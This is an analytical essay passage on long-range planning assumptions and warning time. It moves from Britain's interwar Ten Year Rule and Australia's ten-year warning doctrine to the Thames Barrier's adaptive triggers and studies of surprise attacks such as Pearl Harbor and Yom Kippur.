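The rise in 1934–35 was only £5.4 million, and just half a million of it went to the Air Force, the service that would have to face Germany first. More than two thirds of the equipment money for 1934–35 to 1938–39 came in the last two years. The state-owned Royal Ordnance Factories, which made guns and explosives, got none of this money until 1936–37, five years after the Chiefs of Staff had warned about the armaments industry.

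Money that arrives late is worth less than the same money earlier, because factories can absorb only so much at a time. The Air Force's Scheme F, which the Cabinet approved in February 1936, called for more than 8,000 new aircraft in three years. By the spring of 1938, two thirds of the way through, manufacturers had delivered 4,500. About 3,000 of these came from orders under earlier programmes and were not of the most advanced types. The Spitfire and the Wellington bomber were not yet in production. By then the Air Ministry had ordered as many aircraft as the industry could build, and factory capacity was replacing money as the limit on expansion.

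Ministers caused part of this bottleneck by choosing not to let rearmament disturb civilian business. For that reason, they put back the completion of Scheme F by six months in 1936. As late as autumn 1937, the minister for coordinating defence reminded the Chiefs of Staff that the work must not interfere with normal trade. Skilled labour was scarce, and Weldon argues that the Treasury worried more about manpower and industrial capacity than about the cost of borrowing. But the workforce in aircraft factories doubled in the year to June 1939, once the government had decided that aircraft mattered more than exports.

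On the ground, air defence had fallen further behind. *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, a chapter of the official history of home defence, reports that when the rule ended, the Air Force had 42 of its 52 home squadrons, but there were only about a third as many part-time soldiers to operate the guns and searchlights as a war would require. One outer belt of guns had a single battery instead of the intended four artillery brigades. When Britain came close to war over Czechoslovakia in September 1938, the Army still had only about a third of the guns and searchlights it considered necessary for London, and six of the 26 fighter squadrons available for home defence had the most modern fighters.

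The Army hoped to send two divisions to France in that crisis, the same number of infantry divisions Milne had counted seven years earlier. The Navy had too few escort ships and minesweepers to protect convoys.

Planners also lost time, as an unusually direct result of the rule. *Between the Wars*, from the official history of the war economy, describes how the officials in charge of supply asked in 1928 what kind of war they should plan for. They asked whether the country would be mountainous or flat, with or without railways, and hot or cold. The Committee of Imperial Defence could not tell them. The Chiefs of Staff could not describe the next great war because the Cabinet had told them not to expect one. Even after 1932, it took considerable time for everyone to accept war with Germany, Japan and possibly Italy as the basis for plans. Until then, nobody could calculate how much steel,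 shipping or labour Britain would need.

### How much was the rule to blame?

The cancellation works as a rough experiment, because the rule disappeared in March 1932 while the slump, the Treasury's views, the talks at Geneva and the voters stayed as they were. If the rule had been the main thing holding spending down, spending should have jumped in the next one or two budgets, but it rose only slightly. This suggests that dropping the rule in 1929 or 1930 would not have raised spending much either. The evidence is imperfect, since the services needed some months to draw up new programmes and might have asked for more if ministers had been less discouraging.

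Most of the individual decisions also appear to have had reasons other than the rule. Successive governments postponed the 52-squadron scheme three times. In 1925 a committee under Lord Birkenhead advised delay because relations with France had improved and the government wanted to save money, and the completion date moved from 1930 to 1936. In 1929 MacDonald's government moved it to 1938, again to save money. The third postponement came during the armament truce, after the rule had ended. Work at Singapore was suspended for separate financial and diplomatic reasons. The plan to suspend the Territorial Army's training camps in 1932 was also meant to save money. Hansard's *Territorial Army* records a War Office minister setting it out in reply to an MP who had asked what the Territorial Army was saving in the "present financial emergency". *Retrenchment and Air Defence* adds that ministers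 seldom applied the rule strictly.

Britain also carried a large debt from the First World War. Weldon puts the interest at more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, about three times what the services cost in 1932–33. Most officials believed that government extravagance had worsened the slump and that only lower spending and taxes could end it. This belief persisted for years after the rule was cancelled. In 1937 the government ordered a review of what rearmament would cost, and RUSI's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* describes each Chief of Staff giving evidence for his own service, in effect bidding against the others. Until the autumn of 1938 all three services had to work within financial limits.

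Public opinion is harder to separate from the rule because it helps explain why ministers adopted it. A review of a recent history, *David French. Deterrence, Coercion, and Appeasement*, describes a general political consensus in the 1920s behind disarmament and the League of Nations. Gibbs writes that Stanley Baldwin and Neville Chamberlain, the Prime Ministers of the later 1930s, "swam with a very strong tide" rather than duping or bullying the country. *When States Appease* argues that Chamberlain also had strong party and electoral reasons to spend money at home. All of these pressures could have influenced policy without an assumption about war.

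Gibbs lists the rule as one of three causes of the 1933 deficiencies, along with a shortage of money and the hopeful foreign policy that had made the rule acceptable. The best evidence that the rule had a separate effect comes from supply planning and from Milne. Supply planning stalled because the Cabinet had ruled out the war it was meant to prepare for. Milne said that military advisers had accepted a smaller Army because of the Cabinet's assumption, though he had a strong motive to blame someone else. The rule probably had little effect on total spending but rather more on preparation.

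### Would earlier rearmament have helped?

There is a serious case that waiting did some good. In the mid-1930s, fast all-metal monoplanes with new engines replaced biplanes, and in 1934 and 1935 the Air Staff did not want to fill their squadrons with types that would soon be obsolete. The delivery figures for 1938 support their view, since two thirds of the aircraft delivered by that spring came from older orders and were not of the best types. Some people have also argued that small budgets led airmen to concentrate on quality. *Retrenchment and Air Defence* finds this unconvincing, because even a completed 52-squadron force would have been weak enough in 1930 to make it obvious that quality mattered.

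The Treasury argued that Britain could not match Germany in a short war, so it had to survive the opening and then outlast Germany with its money, trade and industry. Officials called finance the "fourth arm" of defence, and as late as 1938 the Chancellor warned that too much spending on arms could defeat its own purpose. The argument is coherent, but it depends on Britain surviving the opening. *Early Replacement* judges that the money ministers did allow was not enough either to deter Germany or to prepare Britain fully for war. It also notes that when officials warned of damage to the economy, they had not measured the resources rearmament would use or allowed for how many were idle in the slump.

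Others point out that Britain was much better prepared in September 1939 than a year earlier. It had 39 operational fighter squadrons, 26 of them with modern aircraft, and a working chain of radar stations, and by early October it had more than 150,000 soldiers across the Channel. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* treats appeasement as a strategy that can aim to avoid war at least in the short term, and rejects the traditional view that it was naive. But these gains are a reason to have postponed the war, not the preparations. If one year of nearly full effort achieved so much, starting the slow parts of rearmament earlier would have made the extra year more valuable.

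The best reply to the argument about obsolete aircraft is that factories stay useful longer. A bomber designed in 1932 was of little use in 1940, but a machine shop, a gun-barrel forge or a trained toolmaker could switch to the new design. Scheme F mattered partly because it greatly expanded industrial capacity and gave the aircraft industry the shape it kept for the next six or seven years. In March 1938 the Air Secretary asked the Cabinet to accept a larger programme, mainly so that his ministry could extend capacity, and pointed out that ministers could slow or stop it at any time. The same case could have been made in 1932, when the Chiefs of Staff were warning about the armaments industry and labour was plentiful.

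Paper plans would have cost even less. In 1929, while the rule was in full force, the Treasury wrote a memorandum on how to control prices, wages and imports in a great war, and later work on the war economy started from it. Only the lack of an agreed enemy prevented similar work on supply, and the planners could have used several hypothetical enemies instead.

The capacity argument has limits. Metal monoplanes needed different tools and skills from wood-and-fabric biplanes, so some of the plant kept open in 1932 would have needed expensive conversion. A factory without orders also loses its workers unless someone pays to keep them. Extra money might also have been misspent. In 1934 and 1935 the government wanted a front line that would impress Germany and reassure voters, with few reserves and little industry to support it, and a larger budget could have bought more of the same. The Army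 would have had particular trouble spending well, because until the spring of 1939 the government was not planning to fight a land war in Europe.

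## Warning times and trigger points in other long-range plans

Balfour objected to the rolling Ten Year Rule in 1928 on the grounds that nobody could promise Britain ten years' notice of a war. Under the rule, British planners assumed that no great war would happen for ten years. From the 1970s, Australian defence planners instead assumed that they would get at least ten years' notice, counted from the first signs of a major attack on Australia to the attack itself.

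### Australia's ten years of warning

*Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021) traces the idea to the Strategic Basis papers of the early 1970s, part of the government's classified defence guidance. A 1987 White Paper explained the reasoning to the public for the first time. An attacker would need ships, aircraft and transportable forces that no country in the region had. This equipment was among the most expensive a country could buy, nobody could hide the purchase, and learning to use it together would take years more.

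The ten years were therefore an estimate of an enemy's lead time. This gave the number a basis that the British one lacked, and analysts could check it by watching what other countries bought. It also answered Balfour's objection, at least in principle. If an attacker needs ten years to prepare openly, a country can safely be nine years from readiness, provided it starts work at once.

Australia planned its forces in the same way. The government kept a "core force" in peacetime and planned to expand it when intelligence showed conditions getting worse. Secret guidance from 1983 noted that this relied on the government acting on the warning, and was "not without risks". According to Dibb and Brabin-Smith, some people fundamentally distrusted the idea of "no threat for 10 years". Both men are former senior defence officials, and Dibb wrote the 1986 review that centred military doctrine on defending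 Australia against small regional threats. They therefore have some reason to remember the old policy as prudent, but they say it no longer works.

The Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* defines strategic warning time as the time an adversary would need to launch a major attack once its intent is clear. The weak point of warning time as a planning measure was that it measured how long an enemy would take to acquire forces. A country without a fleet would need years to build one, but a country that already has one needs only to change its mind and mobilise.

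China had visibly grown stronger for two decades, so by the planners' own reasoning the ten-year warning period had begun well before 2020. Yet the 2016 White Paper implied that a major attack on Australian territory was unlikely for 20 years. The planners had a good indicator in Chinese shipbuilding, but nobody seems to have set a level at which the expansion had to begin.

### After Australia dropped the assumption

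The Department of Defence began a review in 2019, and in July 2020 the government announced that ten years of warning was "no longer an appropriate basis for defence planning". The Update describes high-intensity conflict in the region as still unlikely, though less remote than in 2016. But trouble could arrive more quickly than before, so the government concluded that it could no longer count on having time to build up fuel and munitions gradually.

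The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, contrasted this openness with Britain, where the Ten Year Rule "was quietly allowed to lapse" in the words of the historian Stephen Roskill. (It dates the lapse to November 1933, when Britain set up the Defence Requirements Committee, rather than to the Cabinet's decision of March 1932.)

However, Australia was not much quicker than Britain to find new money. The 2020 plan set aside about A$270 billion over ten years for equipment and other capability, compared with A$195 billion in the 2016 ten-year plan. But the newer plan covered later years, when spending was already due to be higher, and the Lowy Institute's *Morrison's defence reset* points out that the government proposed no growth beyond what it had promised in 2016. Ministers then announced more than A$42 billion of further measures without increasing the budget to pay for them.

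That last figure comes from the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023), led by a former defence minister and a former head of the armed forces. The review replaced the ten-year assumption with three planning periods: 2023 to 2025 for the most urgent matters, 2026 to 2030, and 2031 onwards. It also recommended a new strategy every two years instead of occasional White Papers. The government accepted this and promised more money over the coming decade, but it kept overall defence funding at the planned level for the current budget period and paid for new priorities by cancelling or delaying other projects.

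The largest purchase would arrive too late for the shorter warning time. Under the plan that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in March 2023, Australia would buy its first nuclear-powered submarines from the United States in the early 2030s and receive the first Australian-built one in the early 2040s. The first boats would arrive more than ten years after the government dropped the assumption, and the others more than twenty years after. If war came in the late 2020s, Australia would have none of these submarines and would depend on what it can get sooner, such as missiles, fuel stocks and better northern bases, all of which the review also recommended.

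Australia may still have been right to keep the submarines, since they may matter in the 2040s. But even when the old assumption of ten years of warning was sound, planners could never wait for that warning before starting a preparation that takes twenty years, so it had to be in the core force already.

By 2024 both main parties accepted that the ten-year warning time no longer applied. The Strategist's *Why defence warning time requires urgent attention* welcomed the agreement but still argued, four years after the Update, that shorter warning required a radically new approach to defence policy.

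### The British reviews of 2010 and 2015

Dorman argues in *The New ‘Ten Year Rule’ and the Defence ‘Commentariat’* that Britain's 2010 defence review in effect brought back a version of the old rule, though no minister had announced it. The government planned to reorganise the armed forces for conflicts after 2020 and assumed that it would enter no new ones before then. Dorman thinks there was some justification for this, because British troops had left Iraq and were due to leave Afghanistan, no obvious major military threat was close, and the public finances were weak.

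The part about new conflicts failed within months, when Britain joined the intervention in Libya in 2011. By the next review, in 2015, Russia had seized Crimea and Islamic State had emerged in Syria. The government acknowledged these changes and described the dangers as immediate. Yet it now set 2025 as the date for the reorganised forces, and Dorman notes that its main responses, including two new army brigades and two aircraft carriers, would not be ready for about a decade. He calls the intervening years a "window of vulnerability" that ministers could only hope nobody would test.

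The target date was ten years away in 2010 and again in 2015, which fits a rolling horizon but is weaker evidence of one than the minute of 1928. A target date can slip because money ran short or a programme was late, without anyone having decided that peace would last. Large forces also take about ten years to build, whatever ministers believe. To show that the government was relying on a decade of peace, a critic would need to find quicker measures that it turned down, and Dorman's short account lists none. The account does show that the plan made sense only if no serious war came before 2025, and that almost nobody said so. Dorman suggests three possible reasons for this silence: defence commentators were relieved that the review was not worse, the government had given each faction among them something it wanted, or they missed the flaw.

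### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

Assumption-based planning, the RAND method of Dewar and colleagues (1993), is meant to find unstated assumptions like that one. Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan, keep the important ones, and ask which of those a plausible event could make false within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, they look for signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions.

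A signpost is an event or threshold showing that an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. For Australia, a Chinese military base in the South Pacific would be one. Dibb and Brabin-Smith write that planners have long expected such a base to widen the range of threats. A shaping action is meant to influence whether the assumption fails, such as Australian diplomacy that gives Pacific island governments reasons to refuse a base. A hedging action, such as stockpiling fuel, prepares for the possibility that shaping doesn't work.

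The same event can matter in more than one way, and the method helps planners distinguish the responses. A government that puts all its effort into diplomacy will have no fuel if diplomacy fails. Australia had signposts for decades, but a list of signposts does not specify how far an indicator may move before someone has to act.

### Working back from the point of failure

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot and colleagues, 2013) starts with the conditions under which the present policy would stop meeting its objective, which it calls an adaptation tipping point. For example, a sea wall might work until the sea has risen another 40 centimetres. Planners first write down that condition, then use several scenarios to estimate when it might arrive. They also map which policies can follow which, so that a cheap step today does not block a better one later.

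It helps to set the condition before the date, because engineers who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on how much water the wall will hold back.

Someone then has to allow for the time it takes to build a replacement. Write $x^*$ for the level at which the policy fails, $r$ for the yearly rise in the indicator, $L$ for the lead time and $R$ for the interval between reviews. If the rise is steady, the decision has to come when the indicator reaches

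$$x_{\text{decide}} = x^* - r(L + R).$$

The $R$ is there because the indicator may cross the line just after a review, when nobody will look again for years.

Suppose the wall fails at 40 centimetres of sea level rise, a replacement takes 20 years, and planners review the decision every five years. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, the decision is due at 20 centimetres, which is 25 years away. At 16 millimetres a year, the formula gives zero and the decision is due today, so doubling the rate removes the whole 25-year wait rather than halving it. If the rise is accelerating, the formula sets the trigger too late, because $r$ will be higher during construction than it was when the planners measured it.

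### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences are the best-known case of a public body planning this way. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, shuts out storm tides. Pressure to build it came after the flood of 1953. According to the Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, the authorities chose the location in the late 1960s, began work in 1974 and opened the barrier in 1984. Construction took about a third of the 31 years between the flood and the opening, and deciding and preparing took the rest.

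The designers of the Thames Barrier expected it to last until about 2030, based on climate assumptions from the early 1970s. GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024) gives a lead time of 20 to 30 years for a major change to the defences, so work on a successor would have had to start between 2000 and 2010 to be ready by 2030. The planners started at about the right time, since the project that produced the Thames Estuary 2100 plan ran from 2003 to 2009. They concluded that the barrier could serve until 2070.

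The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, checks a set of indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over the last decade* (2021) lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, and the number of people and properties on the floodplain.

One trigger is how often the Thames Barrier closes, because frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans* reports that London would need new defences if closures averaged 50 a year or more. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* gives four closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s and 75 in the 2000s. There were about 50 in the exceptionally stormy winter of 2013–14, but that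 winter did not set off the trigger because the threshold is an average. Using an average prevents one freak season from changing the plan, but it also delays the signal if the climate has changed.

The first full review, in 2023, brought several dates forward. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, defences upstream of the barrier now need raising by 2050 instead of 2065, and the choice of what replaces the barrier is due by 2040 instead of 2050. Downstream, the deadline for higher walls is still 2040, but the agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan them instead of five. Planning therefore has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. The start moved because the planners had underestimated the lead time, not because of a change in sea level.

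The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the deadlines may change again if projections change, but the required heights of the defences will not. The agency has seven options open for the barrier and, until it picks one, intends to obtain rights to the land that each would need. This hedge is fairly expensive because the riverbank is crowded.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to the Greenwich Wire, that senior officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because it is closing more often than they had anticipated. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. The agency replied that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

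If those figures are right, the 2040 decision date is too late. With 30 years of construction, a barrier that has to work by 2050 had to be started in 2020, and one for 2060 has to be started in 2030. Even for 2070, a decision in 2040 would leave no slack. The plan to have land ready for 2050 would also be late. Thirty years is the pessimistic end of the range, and with 20 years of construction the start would fall between 2030 and 2040. The Greenwich Wire also reports a forecast of 50 closures a year by 2035, which would reach the trigger level five years before the decision is due.

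The monitoring has detected the problem, and officials have passed it on while some time remains, but it is unclear whether ministers will act on it. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimated that the entire programme up to 2100, including a new barrier, would cost £16.2 billion. The new estimate for the barrier alone is higher, although the two figures may use different price bases.

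### Who owns the assumption and who pays

| Plan | Who owned the assumption | What could end it | What people paid for in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Year Rule, 1928 version | The Cabinet | A decision by ministers | Very little |
| Australia's ten years of warning | The government, advised by the defence department | A decision by ministers | A core force and regional intelligence |
| British reviews of 2010 and 2015 | Nobody, because it was unstated | Nothing specific | Large equipment due about ten years later |
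| Thames Estuary 2100 | The Environment Agency | A fixed date, or a review that brings the date forward | Maintenance, monitoring and rights to land |

The Thames plan assumes that the present barrier will be good enough until 2070, so the deadline for a decision will arrive even if everyone forgets about the plan. In the two defence cases where ministers had stated an assumption, by contrast, the assumption stayed in force until they found the time and courage to drop it.

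Ownership in London is more complicated than the table suggests. According to the Environment Agency, third parties maintain some of the defences along the estuary, mostly upstream of the barrier. The agency needs them, along with landowners and councils, to help meet its deadlines. A trigger can oblige the agency to reconsider its dates, but it can't make a borough council pay for a wall. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* reports that the plan's advisers asked the environment secretary for legal force in planning decisions and a long-term source of money.

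The agency can also influence its own indicator. Higher walls upstream would let it leave the gates open on more high tides, so the number of closures would fall even while the sea kept rising. The agency intends to use walls this way, which is sensible, but a falling count would not by itself show that London had become safer from the largest storms.

These cases, like the Ten Year Rule, cannot show how often ten-year assumptions fail, because people remember the failures. Australia's assumption partly corrects for this, because no major attack came in the roughly half century it was in effect, and the country avoided keeping a much larger force throughout. If the government had quietly dropped it in, say, 2005, hardly anyone outside Australia would have heard of it. Businesses and ministries must have held many other such assumptions that turned out well and that nobody wrote about.

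The evidence for the Thames design is thin for a different reason. The design has produced earlier dates, as intended, but nobody has yet had to replace a barrier on its schedule. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018), some of whom practise this kind of planning, quote an earlier finding that "very little work has been done to evaluate" how people use adaptation pathways or how useful they find them.

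Sea level is also unusually easy to monitor. Hatchwell (2021), summarising the agency's ten-year monitoring review, reports that the estuary has risen by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. At that rate, it rises less than two centimetres between five-year checks, and everyone measures it in the same units. AI systems can go from failing a task to doing it routinely in less than five years, and researchers still disagree about which tasks to measure. If an indicator moves fast enough, the subtraction above gives a decision date that has already passed.

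## What studies of surprise attack found about warning

London's planners can measure sea level with a gauge, but governments that fear an attack have to work from fragments of evidence, some of which the enemy may have planted. Historians and intelligence officers have studied many surprise attacks since the Second World War. They often find that governments kept an assumption despite receiving evidence against it, as happened with the Ten Year Rule.

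Studies of surprise attack distinguish strategic warning, which indicates that an attack is likely in the coming weeks or months, from tactical warning, which indicates that an attack is imminent or has begun. Tactical warning leaves an army enough time to man its guns but not to build them.

### Pearl Harbor and the noise around it

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the RAND historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why Japan's attack on the American fleet in December 1941 came as a surprise. Several government agencies each had some of the relevant information, but nobody at the centre put it together. Some of it got lost in noise, meaning information that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy rules kept some from people who might have understood it.

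Noise in this sense can be true. Officials who expected Japan to advance south were right, and it did so that same week, but their expectation did not help them foresee another attack. Collecting more information would probably have brought in more noise along with more signals.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the book's foreword, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints in part. He called Pearl Harbor a "supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government. He thought the danger was "a poverty of expectations", a routine obsession with dangers that are familiar rather than likely.

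Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), disputes that the Americans had enough intelligence before Pearl Harbor. According to a review from Air University Press, he thinks they lacked tactical intelligence and also reacted poorly to what they had. This is hard to settle from Pearl Harbor alone, because anyone who reads the 1941 files today knows where the Japanese carriers were heading and can pick out the pages that matter, which no officer could do at the time.

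### Warnings that leaders heard

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that major failures come mainly from leaders' psychology, not from analysts missing data, since people in authority often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. His later book *Surprise Attack* found missed chances to react to unmistakable warnings before the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts.

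China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950 fits his argument well. China had explicitly said it would intervene if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, yet its intervention surprised the US government. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) gives several reasons. Many China specialists expected an attack on Taiwan instead, people found it hard to believe that China would take on American troops, and leaders were reluctant to accept intelligence that might have required a change of policy. Nobody stated any odds at the time, but a later calculation using the evidence available in mid-November 1950 put them at 3 to 1 in favour of a major intervention.

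Cynthia Grabo was an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and worked mostly on warning. She observes that the more serious the action an official may have to take, the more proof he is likely to want. Analysts know this and choose calm, qualified wording, so a reader may not realise he has been warned. They hold back further when they expect nobody to act. She thinks this partly explains the restrained warnings before North Korea's attack in 1950, because analysts believed the United States would not respond to an attack. If she is right, a leader's reluctance to act can weaken an estimate before he reads it. Betts also argues that analysis and decision affect each other, and concludes that intelligence failure is inseparable from policy failure.

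British intelligence on Germany in the 1930s is a harder case for Betts's argument, because the estimates were often wrong. Wesley Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy* describes how the armed services' intelligence directorates and the semi-secret Industrial Intelligence Centre held different views of German power, which senior officials then tried to fit into existing military and diplomatic policy. He concludes that faulty assessments were crucial in shaping appeasement. In 1932 ministers accepted the Chiefs of Staff's warnings but did little about them. Later in the decade, even ministers who were willing to act could still have been relying on wrong estimates.

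### Indicator lists and how people misuse them

An indicator list names actions that a country would probably take before going to war. American agencies began compiling these lists in about 1948, mainly about the Soviet Union. The agencies drew on logic, military doctrine and the country's behaviour in recent crises. They might break "mobilization of manpower" into a dozen specific items to look for.

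Grabo, who helped to run this system, points out that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a list, and that intelligence services will observe fewer still. A mostly blank list may therefore mean either that no crisis is developing or that the services have missed the signs of one. "The mere ticking off of items", she writes, has never produced warning. She suspects that the main benefit comes from compiling the list, because analysts have to work out what the other side would need to do.

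The agencies also tried sorting indicators by how long before an attack each should appear, but gave this up as misleading. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had deployed to the border in early May, but in Hungary in 1956 the Soviet Union made all its preparations in a few days.

Another mistake is to rely on the latest news. Grabo notes that signs of war can thin out in the last ten days or two weeks before an attack because most preparations are complete. A daily bulletin will then report that things are quiet. She recommends keeping a running chronology of everything unusual, ordered by when each event happened rather than when it was reported.

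A chronology also makes it harder to dismiss the signs one at a time. Suppose analysts see eight unusual movements and think each has a 50% chance of being harmless. If these chances were independent, all eight would be harmless only 1 time in 256. But a single large military exercise could explain all eight, and then the chance might be close to 50%. Critics of an alarm should therefore have to offer one explanation that covers all the signs, rather than a separate one for each. In October 1973, Israeli intelligence could offer a military exercise as such an explanation.

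### Israel's Concept

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the fast day of Yom Kippur. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed the surprise largely on the intelligence branch's attachment to what Israelis called the Concept. It had two parts:

- Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, particularly at the main airfields.
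- Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

The Concept was a planning assumption with a built-in trigger. Israel could discount a major war until Egypt acquired certain weapons, which The Wilson Quarterly (2014) lists as long-range fighter aircraft and Scud missiles. Having a trigger made it better designed than the 1928 version of the Ten Year Rule, which named no observation that would end it. The Concept also rested on reliable sources, and events had seemed to confirm it several times. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, defends flexible working assumptions as natural and commonplace, since someone has to choose between alternatives. That is a fair defence of having a Concept, but the trigger in this one did not work.

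On the usual account, Egypt stopped needing the weapons when President Anwar Sadat decided on a limited war during 1972. Improved air defences would protect his forces while they took a small part of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. He hoped this would start a political process that would return the rest. The plan did not require bombing Israeli airfields first, but Israeli intelligence kept watching for the aircraft needed to do so.

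Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* describes the Concept more broadly, as the belief that Arab states would not start a war they could not win. Tracking Egypt's weapons tested that belief only if winning meant defeating Israel's armed forces, and Sadat could achieve his political aims even if he lost militarily. The trigger should have been linked to those aims as well as to his aircraft, though aims are much harder to observe.

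*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), which uses minutes of government and general staff meetings, gives a different account, in which Egypt did meet the condition when Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived there in April 1973. Israel's leaders could no longer dismiss the possibility of war. They shared their analysis with the White House, updated their military plans, and directed the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. The date was about right, but the directive had no effect as war approached in late September and early October.

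Both accounts could be partly true, because people could disagree about whether a few borrowed squadrons counted as "sufficient" air power. On either account, the arrival of aircraft did not oblige anyone to call up reservists.

### The promise of warning

Israel's defence plans relied on reservists, who needed time to mobilise. The director of military intelligence had promised the army enough notice of an all-out attack to call them up in an orderly way. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Because the army relied on this promise, nobody had prepared a detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone. Planners using Dewar and colleagues' method would have noticed this gap, because under that method they prepare early when they cannot count on warning.

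The intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, told the Commission that he was relying on certain excellent sources to show him if his analysts were wrong. Israel had placed secret eavesdropping devices inside Egypt, known as the "special means of collection". Using the devices risked exposing them, and historians and former officers say Zeira refused to switch them on until a few days before the war, and then for only several hours. Zeira denies this. Ministers took the lack of alarming intercepts as reassurance, but it was not evidence of safety if the devices were off.

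There was plenty of other evidence. In September, after a summit in Cairo with the Egyptian and Syrian presidents, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Tel Aviv and, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, passed on their view of the situation along with his own. The Egyptian and Syrian armies massed at the front lines in unprecedented numbers. Intelligence officers explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like earlier ones. On the night of 4 October, they learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. This troubled Zeira, who had no good explanation for it, but he kept to his assessment.

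On 5 October, Israeli military intelligence circulated a long list of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but rated war improbable. Five of its six senior analysts on the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely, but the generals and ministers who read the document did not know that. Israel could not get an independent second opinion from Washington, because American estimates drew heavily on Israel's own. The CIA had also concluded that the Arabs would not attack, as the agency's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) acknowledges.

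The clear warning came from a highly placed Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, who met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London. Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War, October 1973* records that Prime Minister Golda Meir got the news by telephone at 3:50 a.m. on the day of the attack. Military intelligence expected war at 6 p.m., but it began at about 2 p.m. The army had roughly ten hours to make preparations it had planned to carry out in an orderly way over a longer period. Israel won the war, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died.

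### What the spring alarm did

Reports in the spring of 1973 suggested that Egypt would attack in mid-May. In the usual account, Israel's defence minister and its chief of staff, David Elazar, readied the army and called up some reserves, at considerable cost, against the advice of Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence. No attack came. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* argues that this greatly strengthened the belief that Israel's army was deterring Egypt and Syria. Zeira's advice had also proved correct before signs of war appeared again in the autumn.

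*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* disputes much of this story too. According to the minutes, Israel's leaders did not regard war as imminent that spring, the steps they took were for the medium and long term, and the reservists were there for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, the story of an expensive false alarm may owe much to flawed memories. Alert fatigue (discounting alarms after earlier ones came to nothing) is still a plausible part of the explanation, but the case is weaker evidence for it than often supposed. Zeira already believed in the Concept, so he would probably have doubted the autumn warnings even if the spring had been quiet.

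People can also miscount false alarms. If no attack came in May, Egypt might never have intended one, might have postponed it, or might have been deterred by Israel's preparations. Only the first possibility is a good reason to trust Zeira more in October. Grabo warns of a similar problem when analysts guess a date. They can be right that an attack is coming but wrong about the day, and people then relax just before it happens.

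She also saw the opposite reaction. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, many of the officials it had most surprised became the most worried that the Soviet Union would invade Romania. They were responding more to their last mistake than to the evidence, since there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering at the Romanian border.

Before the war, the deputy chief of staff, Israel Tal, tried to persuade Elazar to call up reserves. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, he argued that a needless call-up would waste money and spoil the holidays, while a missed attack would be a disaster. This argument is strong for a single decision but weaker as a policy, because it would also justify a call-up for every Egyptian exercise. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

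Partial measures can make the choice easier. On 5 October, Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) treats this as deliberate risk management. The Commission thought he should also have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week and an extensive one on 5 October, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear.

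### Can organisations do better?

Betts doubts that any reorganisation can prevent such failures, because the evidence will always be ambiguous and reforms decay once the memory of the last disaster fades. In 1978 he considered the usual proposals, including worst-case analysis, devil's advocates, mergers of agencies, and rewards and penalties for analysts. He judged them either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or liable to create new problems while solving old ones. For example, a worst-case policy could have kept Israel mobilised for much of the year.

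Dahl is more hopeful because he also studied attacks that were prevented. He finds that prevention depends less on imagination or better analysis than on precise, tactical intelligence and leaders who will listen to it and act. But Israel had both on the morning of 6 October, the day it was attacked. Marwan's warning named the day and both attackers, and Meir agreed to mobilise within hours. Precise evidence tends to arrive late. It may still come in time to stop a bomb plot, but it is of little use for preparations that take years. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* adds that intelligence assessments are not designed to predict specific events, so an official who insists on that kind of warning may never get it.

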